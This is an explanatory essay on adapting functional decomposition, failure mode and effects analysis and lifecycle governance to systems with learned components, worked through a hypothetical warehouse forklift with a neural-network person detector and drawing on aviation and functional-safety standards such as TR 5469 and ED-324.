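# Using functional decomposition, failure analysis and lifecycle governance in systems with AI components

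## The three methods and what a learned component changes

Functional decomposition, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and lifecycle governance are engineering methods for keeping hazardous machines safe. Makers of aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial plant use them together. In functional decomposition, engineers divide what a system must do into smaller functions, each with defined inputs, outputs and requirements. In an FMEA, they list the ways each function can fail, with the causes, effects and existing controls, and decide which failures to deal with first. Lifecycle governance is the roles, approvals, records and monitoring an organisation uses to control the system from concept to retirement.

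Engineers developed these methods for parts that people design in detail, such as valves, circuits and hand-written software. Many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include a camera system that recognises pedestrians and a language model that plans and carries out tasks. Engineers can still use the three methods on such systems, but some of the methods' assumptions no longer hold.

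### From a function to a controlled change

A hypothetical driverless forklift carries pallets around a warehouse and must stop whenever a person is in its path. All numbers given for it are illustrative. Most of the forklift is conventional machinery, including a hydraulic valve that opens on a stop command and lets pressurized fluid reach the brakes.

Decomposition starts from the whole vehicle and works down. *Functional Architecture as the Core of Model-Based Systems Engineering*, a Boeing presentation (Carson and Sheeley, 2012), shows this for a road vehicle. "Decrease speed" is a function of the vehicle, and under it are "apply friction", which is assigned to the brakes, and "transmit torque", which is assigned to the wheels. The presentation deliberately keeps functions separate from parts, so the same functions can be assigned to different hardware. Another of its diagrams assigns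 accelerating, turning and decelerating to a drive train, a steering system and brakes in one design, and to a set of wheels with their own electric motors in another.

For the forklift's valve, the input is an electrical stop command, the output is pressure at the brakes, and the requirement is full pressure within 150 milliseconds. Once engineers have written that down, they can list the failure modes, which are the particular ways a function can go wrong. The valve may stay shut, open late, open without a command, or feed only one of the two wheels.

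FMEA is the procedure for working through such a list. It comes from the United States military, which wrote down a version in the late 1940s. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, give the generic steps:

1. Identify the functional requirements and break the functions down in detail.
2. List the failure modes of each component or function.
3. Find the part-level causes of each failure mode.
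4. Work out the effects, both locally and on the larger system.
5. Rate each failure mode for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and multiply the ratings.
6. Propose actions that reduce the risk or compensate for it.

The product in step 5 is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

Analysts usually rate each factor from 1 to 10, so the number ranges from 1 to 1,000. The detection scale is easy to misread because a 10 means that the failure or its cause is very hard to notice in time. Part of the valve's table might look like this, with illustrative ratings.

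| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays shut on a stop command | Coil burns out | Truck does not brake | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Opens 300 milliseconds late | Dirt in the fluid makes the valve stick | Truck stops 0.6 metres too far on | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Opens with no command | Short circuit in the wiring | Truck halts abruptly and may shed its load | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

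A truck moving at 2 metres per second covers the 0.6 metres in 300 milliseconds. The late valve ranks highest, although a valve that never opens would be worse, because dirt is common and a slightly slow valve goes unnoticed. The number is a product of three judgements, not a measurement, so it is useful only for ordering the work. The team fits a filter, which lowers occurrence from 4 to 2, and has the truck time its brake pressure at every start, which lowers detection from 6 to 2. The new number is 9 × 2 × 2 = 36.

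The analysis has added a requirement that the truck must not move if pressure takes longer than 150 milliseconds to build up at the start-up check. Because of this requirement, technicians test the valve on a bench by running cold and dirty fluid through it and timing several thousand openings. They also slow a valve deliberately and confirm that the truck does not move.

A year later the supplier offers a seal made of a different rubber. Under lifecycle governance, a mechanic may not fit it until the change has been approved. An engineer files a change request, looks up the FMEA rows and requirements that involve the seal, and repeats the cold timing test. A named person approves the result, and the records show which trucks carry which seal. This takes little work because the links from function to failure mode to requirement to test already exist. Without them, the engineer would have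 to analyse the brakes again from the beginning. Even conventional projects often fail to maintain these links. Shefa and Topcu point out that safety analysts tend to copy information out of the design by hand, so any later change to the design makes their analysis out of date.

Engineers commonly draw the sequence as a V. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divides it into three phases. Requirements and design run down the left arm, implementation sits at the bottom, and verification and validation run up the right arm. Verification checks whether engineers built the thing correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right thing. For example, timing the valve on a bench is verification, while driving the finished truck towards a dummy in a real warehouse aisle is validation.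 Each test on the right arm checks a requirement at the same height on the left, which is why engineers have kept using the V.

### Random failures, systematic faults and integrity levels

The classical standards treat the coil that burns out as a random failure and the valve that sticks in the cold as a systematic fault. A random failure is a physical breakdown with a measurable rate. Coils of a given type burn out at some average frequency, but nobody can predict which one will fail next. A systematic fault is built into the design and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. If the designer chose a rubber that stiffens below five degrees, every valve of that type will be slow below that temperature.

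Software has only systematic faults. The ISO/TR 12489 definition reproduced in the *Random Failure* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, describes bugs as pre-existing faults that cause a failure when the input data activate them. Hardware has many systematic faults too. The ILO Encyclopaedia includes errors in the requirements specification and poor protection against humidity, alongside physical breakdown, among the reasons an electronic control card might fail.

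The effect of random failures can be calculated. If a system works only when all its functions work, and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. In Carson and Sheeley's example, four functions with reliabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.9999 and 0.99 give a product of about 0.987. The weakest function accounts for most of the loss, so it is the one to spend money on. A designer can also add a second valve, since both coils are very unlikely to burn out on the same day. None of this helps with the stiff rubber, because the second valve has the same seal and sits in the same cold warehouse.

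Standards bodies handle the difference through integrity levels, which set how rigorous development must be according to the harm a failure could do. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, and the car industry has its own scale from A to D. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the failure targets for each IEC 61508 level. At level 4, the highest, which critical railway signalling functions often need, a continuously operating function may have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The looser limit is one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of operation. These targets, however, are for random hardware failures.

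For software and for design mistakes in general, the level mainly determines how much care developers must take and prove they took, including the number of reviews, the independence of the reviewers and the thoroughness of the tests. In its reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained that an aircraft maker must address both random failures and development errors, but that for the errors, a level of confidence in the development process replaces a safety objective such as "extremely improbable". In a joint report, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describe this approach, called development assurance, as the common way to certify aircraft software and electronics, and consider that it has met safety needs so far. That is a fair reading of aviation's record, but the record is for software that people wrote, and a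 careful process is evidence of safety only if it tends to remove the faults that matter.

The forklift's person detector doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training so that the network marks people in camera images. Suppose it misses a worker crouching in an orange vest in front of orange shelving. Nothing has broken, and the same image will produce the same miss tomorrow, so this looks like a systematic fault. (Car-safety engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for a hazardous limit like this in a system that works as built.) Yet nobody can list all such images, so developers count misses over a large sample and report a rate, as they would for coils. This similarity is misleading, because a coil's failure rate depends on physics and use, and the manufacturer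 can look it up. The detector's rate depends on how often people crouch in front of orange shelves, and a new uniform could change it overnight.

Aviation specialists have trouble settling whether a learned component can be called correct. One slide in a presentation for the FAA on SAE International and EUROCAE's draft machine-learning standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), classes a deployed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It does not reconcile the two statements, although a component with an accepted error rate is not correct in the way a brake-timing routine is.

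### Three assumptions that training strains

Functional decomposition, failure analysis and lifecycle governance worked smoothly for the valve because of three conditions that its engineers had no reason to question. They could trace each requirement to a detail of the design, any fault had a specific location, and the approved design stayed fixed until someone approved a change.

The aviation industry examined early on how far its standards depend on conditions like these. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, set up a joint effort through committee G-34 and working group WG-114. Their statement of concerns, issued as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), assesses whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems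 are compatible with how people develop machine learning. The announcement of *ER-022* describes it as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used". In *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the trade journalist Graham Warwick summarised the conclusion as "not adequate".

This is expert consensus rather than experimental evidence, but it still deserves weight because the group of more than 500 engineers included aircraft and equipment makers who would have profited from a more convenient answer. The slow progress since then also suggests the gap is real. In early 2021 the group planned to issue its first standard in 2022, but according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, that standard is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

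The committees' complaint is strongest on traceability. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to be able to trace any requirement to the code that implements it and back again. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a keynote on the committees' work, uses pedestrian detection as its example of a problem that is hard to specify, and adds that the resulting software is hard to relate to requirements. These difficulties are separate. The first is that no engineer can refine "Detect every person in the truck's path" into a description of what a person looks like in pixels, which the next level of the V would need. The second is that, at the bottom of the V, an inspector could not point to any weight or group of weights as the implementation of "person".

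A learning component is specified by a set of training examples instead of a detailed specification. According to the National Academies, this set will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network behaves smoothly, so that an input between training examples should produce an answer between theirs. Some learning algorithms do this poorly. The network may also have learned a rule that no one intended. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Every bear in the snow was a correct example, but the examples still specified the wrong thing. If the dataset is the whole specification, nobody can say that the dataset is wrong, because there is nothing to compare it with.

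Once training is over and the weights no longer change, a network like the one in the forklift ordinarily gives the same answer for the same image. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore mostly mistaken about this kind of network when it attributes the problem in part to unpredictability. It quotes an earlier aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic", and argues that a trained network does not reliably give the same output for the same input. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, is more accurate. It says that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but follow from learned correlations rather than from requirements that people wrote. Even if the inspector repeats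 the test and gets the same answer, she still has no chain of reasons connecting that answer to the requirement.

The second assumption, that a fault has a location, underlies step 3 of the FMEA, where analysts look for part-level causes. For the valve, they found a coil, dirt and a wire. In ordinary software, they would find a line of code. Testers of critical software measure how much of the code their tests have run, so they can find untested code that might still contain a bug. This measure, structural coverage, is useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. For the forklift, one photograph of an empty aisle would achieve full coverage without testing whether the network detects crouching workers.

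The cause that the analyst should enter next to "detector misses a person" often lies outside the network. The training data may contain few crouching people, or an annotator may have forgotten to draw a box around one. The National Academies list both coverage gaps and annotation errors among the sources of mistakes, along with the tendency of learning methods to do worse on uncommon cases. The effects of any of these are spread across the network's weights, so the detector has no faulty part that a technician could replace as they would a coil.

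Even before machine learning, engineers could not always trace a fault to a single component. Traditional FMEA looks at components one at a time, and Shefa and Topcu criticise it for missing failures that arise from interaction. Their example is a power grid in which one substation shuts down, its load moves to the neighbouring substations, and those overload in turn. Learned components make this weakness much worse and extend it to the inside of a single box on the diagram.

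A learned component can easily satisfy the letter of the remaining assumption, that the design is fixed. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a static model as one whose parameters and architecture do not change after training, including in service. The forklift's maker can freeze the detector on the day of approval and ship exactly that file.

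But the warehouse keeps changing after the detector is frozen. The National Academies describe a common problem with medical imaging systems that are trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises even though no one has changed the model. A valve can deteriorate too, but a mechanic can measure its wear, whereas the frozen detector would still match the approved file.

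There is also steady pressure to change the frozen model. The same report finds that in many settings these systems will meet new things even within the conditions they were designed for, and their makers will have to collect data and retrain them. Agogino and colleagues describe the typical result as the replacement of one static model by another. When the supplier changed the rubber in the seal, the engineer could find the affected rows and repeat one test. Retraining, however, can alter weights throughout the network, so a detector that has learned to recognise people on electric scooters may have become slightly worse at recognising people carrying boxes, and no drawing shows which old test results still hold.

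The V fits model training badly, even before deployment. It requires developers to settle the requirements, then build, then test, with a document and an approval at each gate. Model developers train a model, study its errors, add data, and train again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the mismatch between this iterative process and aviation's phase-gated one as a recurring challenge across applications of AI in aviation. Each time the forklift's developers add a batch of images of crouching workers because a test went badly, they also change part of the specification that the test was supposed to check.

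## Dividing the system into functions and choosing which may be learned

An inspector can't find "person" anywhere in the detector's weights, so engineers control a learned component mainly from the outside. They choose what goes into it, what it must put out, and what the rest of the machine does with the result. These choices are part of functional decomposition, and engineers have to make them before anyone collects training data. The work goes in this order:

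1. Name the system's top function and the harm it could do.
2. Split the function until each piece has a single job that someone can test.
3. Write down every interface, including units, timing and the signal for "no answer".
4. Assign each function to a component.
5. For each function, ask whether it needs learning and whether the rest of the system can tolerate a learned component's mistakes.

### The forklift, function by function

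The forklift's top function is to carry pallets between the loading dock and the racks, and the harm is that it may hit somebody on the way. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), repeats the usual definition of a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. For the forklift, the event is a collision with a person in its path and the safe state is a standstill, so its safety function is to stop before it touches anyone.

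TR 5469 also repeats an order of preference from IEC 61508. Designers first try to make the machine inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and leave information for users until last. A fence along the aisle would remove the problem of detecting people, and the company should price one before it buys a camera. In this warehouse, though, people pick goods from the same racks that the trucks serve, so the designers have to move on to protective devices, the only one of the three steps that TR 5469 covers.

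They split stopping into four functions. The figures, like all of the forklift's, are illustrative.

| Function | Component | Output | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find people up to 12 metres ahead | Camera and neural network (the detector) | Each person's positions over the last second and the time of the image, or "cannot see" | Yes |
| Find any object within 3 metres | Safety laser scanner | "Stop" or "clear" | No |
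| Keep to a speed from which the truck can stop | Speed limiter | Speed cap of 2 metres per second, or 0.5 if the camera cannot see | No |
| Decide to stop, and brake | Braking controller and hydraulic valve | Pressure at the brakes | No |

The 3 metres are based on a stopping distance of 2.6 metres. Sensing takes up to 100 milliseconds, the controller 50 and the valve 150, so at 2 metres per second the truck travels 0.6 metres before the brakes engage. It then needs another 2 metres to stop, because braking harder than 1 metre per second squared would throw the load.

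The scanner sweeps an infrared beam across the aisle 20 centimetres above the floor and times the reflections. It can't distinguish a person from a box, but it doesn't have to, because halting for a stray box wastes only a few seconds. But a worker who stands on the bottom shelf and leans out into the aisle is above the beam, so only the camera can detect her.

The output column needs the most care. An empty list from the detector must mean that the network has processed a fresh image and found nobody. If the camera freezes, the detector has to send "cannot see". Otherwise, the controller would get the same message from a frozen camera as from an empty aisle.

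A poor interface can be fatal. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the car sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting in the last five seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. To avoid this problem, the forklift's detector passes on a full second of positions. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car in favour of its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. On the forklift, the camera can trigger an additional stop but cannot cancel one triggered by the scanner.

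Three of the four functions don't need learning. For example, one person can write the rule for limiting speed and another can check it. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for finding a leaning worker in an image, so the choice there is between a learned component and no component. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, describes the choice from the point of view of a safety manager at a sensor maker. He thinks an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but that engineers may one day have to justify leaving AI out.

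### Classifying a learned function under TR 5469

Whether a system can tolerate a learned function depends on what the function's mistakes can do and how well people can check it. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has a scale for each factor. It defines six usage levels for how a system uses AI.

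| Usage level | How the system uses AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The detector triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network warns a technician that the lens is dirty |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can then decide automatically | Learning software generates the braking rule before delivery |
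| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Learning software helps design the lens warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner keeps trucks out of busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of strict separation | A network on another computer reads pallet labels |

The other scale is the technology class. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional-safety standards, such as a linear formula with a few weights that an engineer can read and check. For class II, those standards are not enough, but additional design and testing methods can make up for what they lack. For class III, no known methods can. Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. The code libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic belong in class I, while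 the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III.

Developers can use class I technology at any level under existing standards. Class II technology needs an extra set of requirements at every level from A1 to C, and TR 5469 provides no such requirements for class III at those levels. At level D the class makes no difference, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in service.

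The forklift's detector is at level A1, since nothing else will stop the truck for the leaning worker. The designers could lower the level without changing the network. If they boarded up the fronts of the bottom shelves so that nobody could stand there, the scanner would detect everyone who entered the path, and the detector would only make the stops earlier and gentler. The detector's failure would no longer be critical to keeping the risk acceptable, which is how TR 5469 describes level C.

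The class is harder to settle. Putting the detector in class II requires showing that the additional methods reduce the risk enough, which is most of what a safety case would have to show anyway. So although the scheme is good for exposing what a design relies on, it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular network is good enough.

Designers can be too quick to assign an AI component to level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that forecasts for human operators how hydrogen will spread. Its designers put the AI at level D because a separate emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, performs the safety function. That separation is good design, but the operators are supposed to act on the forecasts, and if a reassuring forecast led them to leave a leak alone, the shutdown system would have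 to step in more often. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand on a safety system. Level C therefore seems to fit better, and it would rule out the online updating that the designers list as an advantage of level D.

TR 5469 is only guidance. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements, but progress has been slow. It was planned as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, but the committee deleted that project in May 2024. A series in several parts replaced it, with no change of scope according to the listing by BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will contain the requirements, according to the German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a set of worked examples,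 has reached the furthest stage in any of the listings. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and a committee draft still faces revision and another vote. Until the specification is published, engineers have TR 5469 and the older standards, some of which explicitly forbid AI, according to TR 5469.

### Aviation's machine learning constituent

Aircraft engineers have been drafting a stricter boundary in ED-324/ARP6983, an unfinished aviation standard whose central idea is the "machine learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE define this as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. A constituent may contain several pieces of hardware and software, or it may be one part of a single piece. Engineers keep their ordinary system and safety processes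 above the constituent and follow the new machine learning process inside it.

Including the data processing in the constituent is sensible. On the forklift, the constituent would be the network plus the code that shrinks each camera image to the network's input size. A programmer who changed how that code rounds pixel values could alter the detector's output without changing any weights. If the code belonged to a different constituent, the people responsible for the detector might never learn of the change.

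The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before delivery and do not adapt afterwards. It also limits how critical a function can be. Aircraft engineers grade development rigour from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those whose failure has no safety effect. The draft goes no higher than level C, with equivalent caps for air traffic systems. Engineers must still carry out the usual assessment of what happens if each function fails, and if the result is above the cap, they cannot use the standard.

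By analogy, the forklift's detector would be over the limit as long as it is the only thing protecting the leaning worker, because its failure could kill her. The designers would have to assign more of her protection to conventional parts. The committees chose the cap deliberately and describe it as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Because of the cap, the standard won't help with the most safety-critical uses of machine learning, where certification is hardest.

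It hasn't appeared yet. In August 2025, the committees still had about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot to address and were aiming for June 2026, six months before the current target. EUROCAE plans to follow it in mid-2027 with an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples.

### One network or several

The forklift's design is modular. An end-to-end design would instead use one network that turns sensor data into steering and braking commands, and developers would train all of it at once on examples of good driving. That design would have no separate detector to classify or test.

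Self-driving car companies have moved towards end-to-end learning, though most keep some structure. Tesla uses a single network from camera images to controls. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a mixed design in December 2025. Waymo trains the components together, and they exchange learned features, which are internal numbers without human-readable labels. The components also produce a readable list of objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. In January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia described the software for a new Mercedes-Benz model as an end-to-end network that runs alongside a conventional safety system. The companies' road records can't show which design is safest, because the fleets also differ in sensors, roads and human supervision.

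TR 5469 is awkward to apply to a neural network that drives a vehicle. Ladkin shows this with a modified NASA F-15 research aircraft whose control system included a neural network that adjusted the controls in flight. He argues that TR 5469 treats the learned part as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults, whereas in the F-15 it was part of the controller, and a wrong command could cause harm directly. Some of his criticism addresses wording about an "algorithm" and a "model" that differs from the published text. The published text refers to a model and its parameters and makes safety depend on both. This difference does not affect his practical conclusion that, if the controller itself is learned, any added protection has to sit between the controller and the actuators. Nvidia's parallel system and Waymo's checking layer follow the same logic.

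### The argument that decomposition saves data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made the best-known mathematical case for modular driving systems in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They argued that a system made of meaningful modules can need exponentially fewer training examples than an end-to-end one. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems.

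The argument starts with a limit on testing. Suppose a system may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and a tester wants to distinguish a system that meets this target from one that fails twice as often. The worse system fails about once in every 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples than that, the tester will probably see no failures from either system and can't tell them apart. If the allowed failure rate is one in a billion, checking the system takes hundreds of millions of examples, and training it is likely to take several orders of magnitude more.

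Decomposition offers a way around the limit. Let z₁ be the event that the detector misses a vehicle somewhere in the image, and z₂ the event that a vehicle is in a dangerous position. An accident needs both:

P(accident) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂)

The paper then assumes that the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general, on the grounds that dangerous vehicles are close and so easier to detect. If this assumption holds, the accident probability is at most P(z₁) × P(z₂), and the tester can estimate each factor separately from a manageable amount of data.

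They generalise this by calling z₁ "c-approximately independent" of z₂ if P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c × P(z₁). For an accident that needs T events to coincide, each of them approximately independent of the ones before it:

P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

In their example, three events each have a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, which gives a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Under their formulas, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurred would be enough to support this bound with 95% confidence.

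That result should make an engineer suspicious. It implies that a system facing one such test every second since the Big Bang would, more likely than not, never have failed. Almost all of that confidence comes from c, which nobody measured.

The forklift shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 overall, and the person is in the truck's path in one of every 50 images of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 2 images in every 100,000 where the detector misses a person in the path. But people in the path of a forklift are often kneeling at a low shelf, close to the lens and half out of the frame. If the detector misses one in 50 of those people, the true figure is 40 in 100,000, and c is 20 instead of about 1. In the worst case, a single condition, such as a power cut that darkens the warehouse, causes all the failures at once. The probability for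 the paper's three events would then be one in a million, roughly 750 billion times the bound.

Engineers can measure c, but they need examples of people in dangerous positions. They can stage these by placing a dummy in a truck's path a few thousand times, which is much quicker than waiting for real encounters. They can do the same with an end-to-end truck, but the modular design also lets them test the detector on stored images from any number of trucks without driving anything.

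There is a deeper problem in the last step, where the authors go from the modules to the whole system. Their bound has the form:

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(system fails | every module works)

They assume that the final term, which covers events such as a sudden tyre explosion, is close to zero. The term also includes every mistake in the decomposition. The forklift's detector may report a person and its brakes may reach full pressure, both on time, yet the truck slides into her on spilled oil because no function on the list was responsible for the state of the floor. Tests of the separate modules can't reveal such failures. To show from testing alone that they are rarer than ε, the company would have to run the whole truck about 1/ε times, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

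Later theory suggests the advantage is smaller, at least for training. It covers models that reach an answer by applying the same learned function repeatedly, so it carries over to driving only loosely. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when training examples include the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps, for a broad range of functions. With only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to the steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) reports that some functions do require this proportional growth, and that for some simple ones, learning from final answers is also very hard computationally. So showing a learner the intermediate steps can save a lot of data, but in these models the saving isn't exponential.

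Sometimes it is even negative. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a two-step task in which the final answer is the same whatever the first step produces. Learning to give only the final answer takes no examples, but learning to get the first step right may take a great many. Similarly, the forklift doesn't need to identify the thing in front of it as a person, a box or a dog to decide whether to stop. The laser scanner skips that step, which is a large part of why designers can use a conventional component there. A decomposition that required recognising every object before braking would have created a hard learning problem for no benefit.

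### What fixed interfaces throw away

A good argument for end-to-end learning over modular design is that a fixed interface between modules discards information. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, made this argument in October 2025. One of his examples contrasts chickens crossing a road with geese that have settled on it. A driver would wait for the chickens and go round the geese, but a planner cannot tell the two cases apart if the perception module reports only "birds" and their positions.

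The forklift's interface loses information in the same way. Suppose the network gives a 40% probability that the shape behind a pallet is somebody's leg. If the designers set the reporting threshold at 50%, the controller gets an empty list. A human driver who was 40% sure would slow down. The designers could add the probability, the direction the person is facing and other details to the message, but they would have to think of each one in advance.

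Joint training deals with this by letting the modules learn what information to pass to each other. It can also give more weight to the mistakes that matter most to the driving. Training a detector alone may penalise missing a person far off to one side as heavily as missing one two metres ahead, whereas joint training penalises each miss according to its effect on the driving. Hu and colleagues, in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), kept separate modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but had them exchange learned features and trained them together. On a standard set of recorded drives, the system planned better than earlier ones, and its planning got worse when they left out the prediction modules.

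This is reasonable evidence that joint training helps, but the test is weak. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li et al., 2024) found that a simple network given little more than the car's own motion, and no camera images, scored about as well on the same recordings. In most of them, the car keeps doing what it was already doing. And because the drives are recorded, a bad plan never leads to a crash.

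Joint training makes the interface between the detector and the planner hard to check. An engineer can check "person, 4.2 metres ahead" with a tape measure, but she has nothing to compare with several hundred learned numbers. A design like Waymo's, which also produces a readable list of objects, recovers part of this ability, but the list is evidence about the driving only if the planner uses it. A network could list a person correctly and still brake late because the planner relied on other features. For the forklift, where the braking decision is simple and a missed person could die, the readable interface is worth the lost information. This is less clear in city traffic, where so much depends on what other people are about to do.

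### Boxes that do not isolate

Even in a modular design, components drawn as separate may depend on each other. TR 5469 lists "non-separability" of system behaviour as a verification problem. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, gives the best-known account. It observes that a learned model mixes its inputs together, so if one input changes, the weight the model should give to all the others may change too. Changes to the training settings or the selection of data may have the same effect. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

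Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience with large commercial systems and ran no experiment. Their slogan overstates the case, since retraining the detector doesn't change the forklift's valve. But changing one learned component can affect others, even across the boundaries drawn on the diagram.

Suppose the forklift's makers add a path predictor, a second network that estimates where a person will walk next. To save computing time, it uses the features that the detector's early layers already calculate. The two networks now share half their weights, although the diagram shows them as separate boxes joined by an arrow. If the team retrains those layers so that the detector recognises people on scooters, the path predictor changes too, even though nobody edited it directly.

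Giving the predictor its own layers would not fully separate it from the detector. If the predictor learned from the detector's output, it learned to correct for the detector's systematic errors. Suppose the old detector placed people 20 centimetres too close, and the predictor learned to add 20 centimetres. The team then releases a more accurate detector, which does better on every measure in its own tests. The predictor still adds 20 centimetres, so the truck now brakes late.

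Two networks can also fail together without exchanging any data. If the same contractor labelled the images for both, and the instructions were to skip anyone more than half hidden, both networks will tend to miss people behind pallets. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on a draft of TR 5469, lists ways to make redundant AI components differ, including separate teams, separate labelling rules, different training data and different ways of posing the problem. Most of these concern how people make the components, which an ordinary block diagram doesn't show. The laser scanner has no training data, so this particular problem doesn't affect it, but that alone doesn't make it independent of the camera.

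A team can address some of this during decomposition. For every learned box, it can record the training data, the labelling rules, any shared layers and any other model whose output the box learned from, and treat each of these as an interface. It can also group the most closely linked models into one constituent, since aviation's definition of the term covers "one or more" models. On the forklift, the detector and the path predictor would form one constituent with one approval, and the team could not release a retrained detector until both networks had passed their tests again.

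## Turning a system safety target into requirements on a learned component

The forklift's designers have given the camera and its network one job, to find people up to 12 metres ahead. They now have to specify how well this detector must work, in terms a developer can build to and a tester can check. For the hydraulic valve, they only had to require full pressure within 150 milliseconds. For the detector, they have to describe the people and conditions it must handle and say how often it may be wrong.

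### What stands in for a full specification

Any written definition of a person soon gets some cases wrong. "A head, two arms and two legs" excludes a worker whose legs are behind a pallet and includes a life-size figure on a safety poster. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's functional-safety standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) attribute this difficulty to the kind of concept being defined. A vehicle that moves among people has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", and there is evidence that rules only partly define these categories and that examples are needed for the rest. The paper repeats an earlier suggestion that functions requiring this kind of recognition may be "inherently unspecifiable".

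Engineers can still write part of the specification. The requirement to identify people so that the truck can avoid them is complete at its own level, and they can trace it to a hazard. They can also specify a few facts about people, such as Salay and colleagues' example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. Software can then discard any taller detection. On the forklift, this filter would prevent some needless stops, but it would not find a worker whom the network had missed. For the rest, engineers specify the conditions of use, the data, the permitted error rate in each condition, and what the system must do when the conditions of use are not met.

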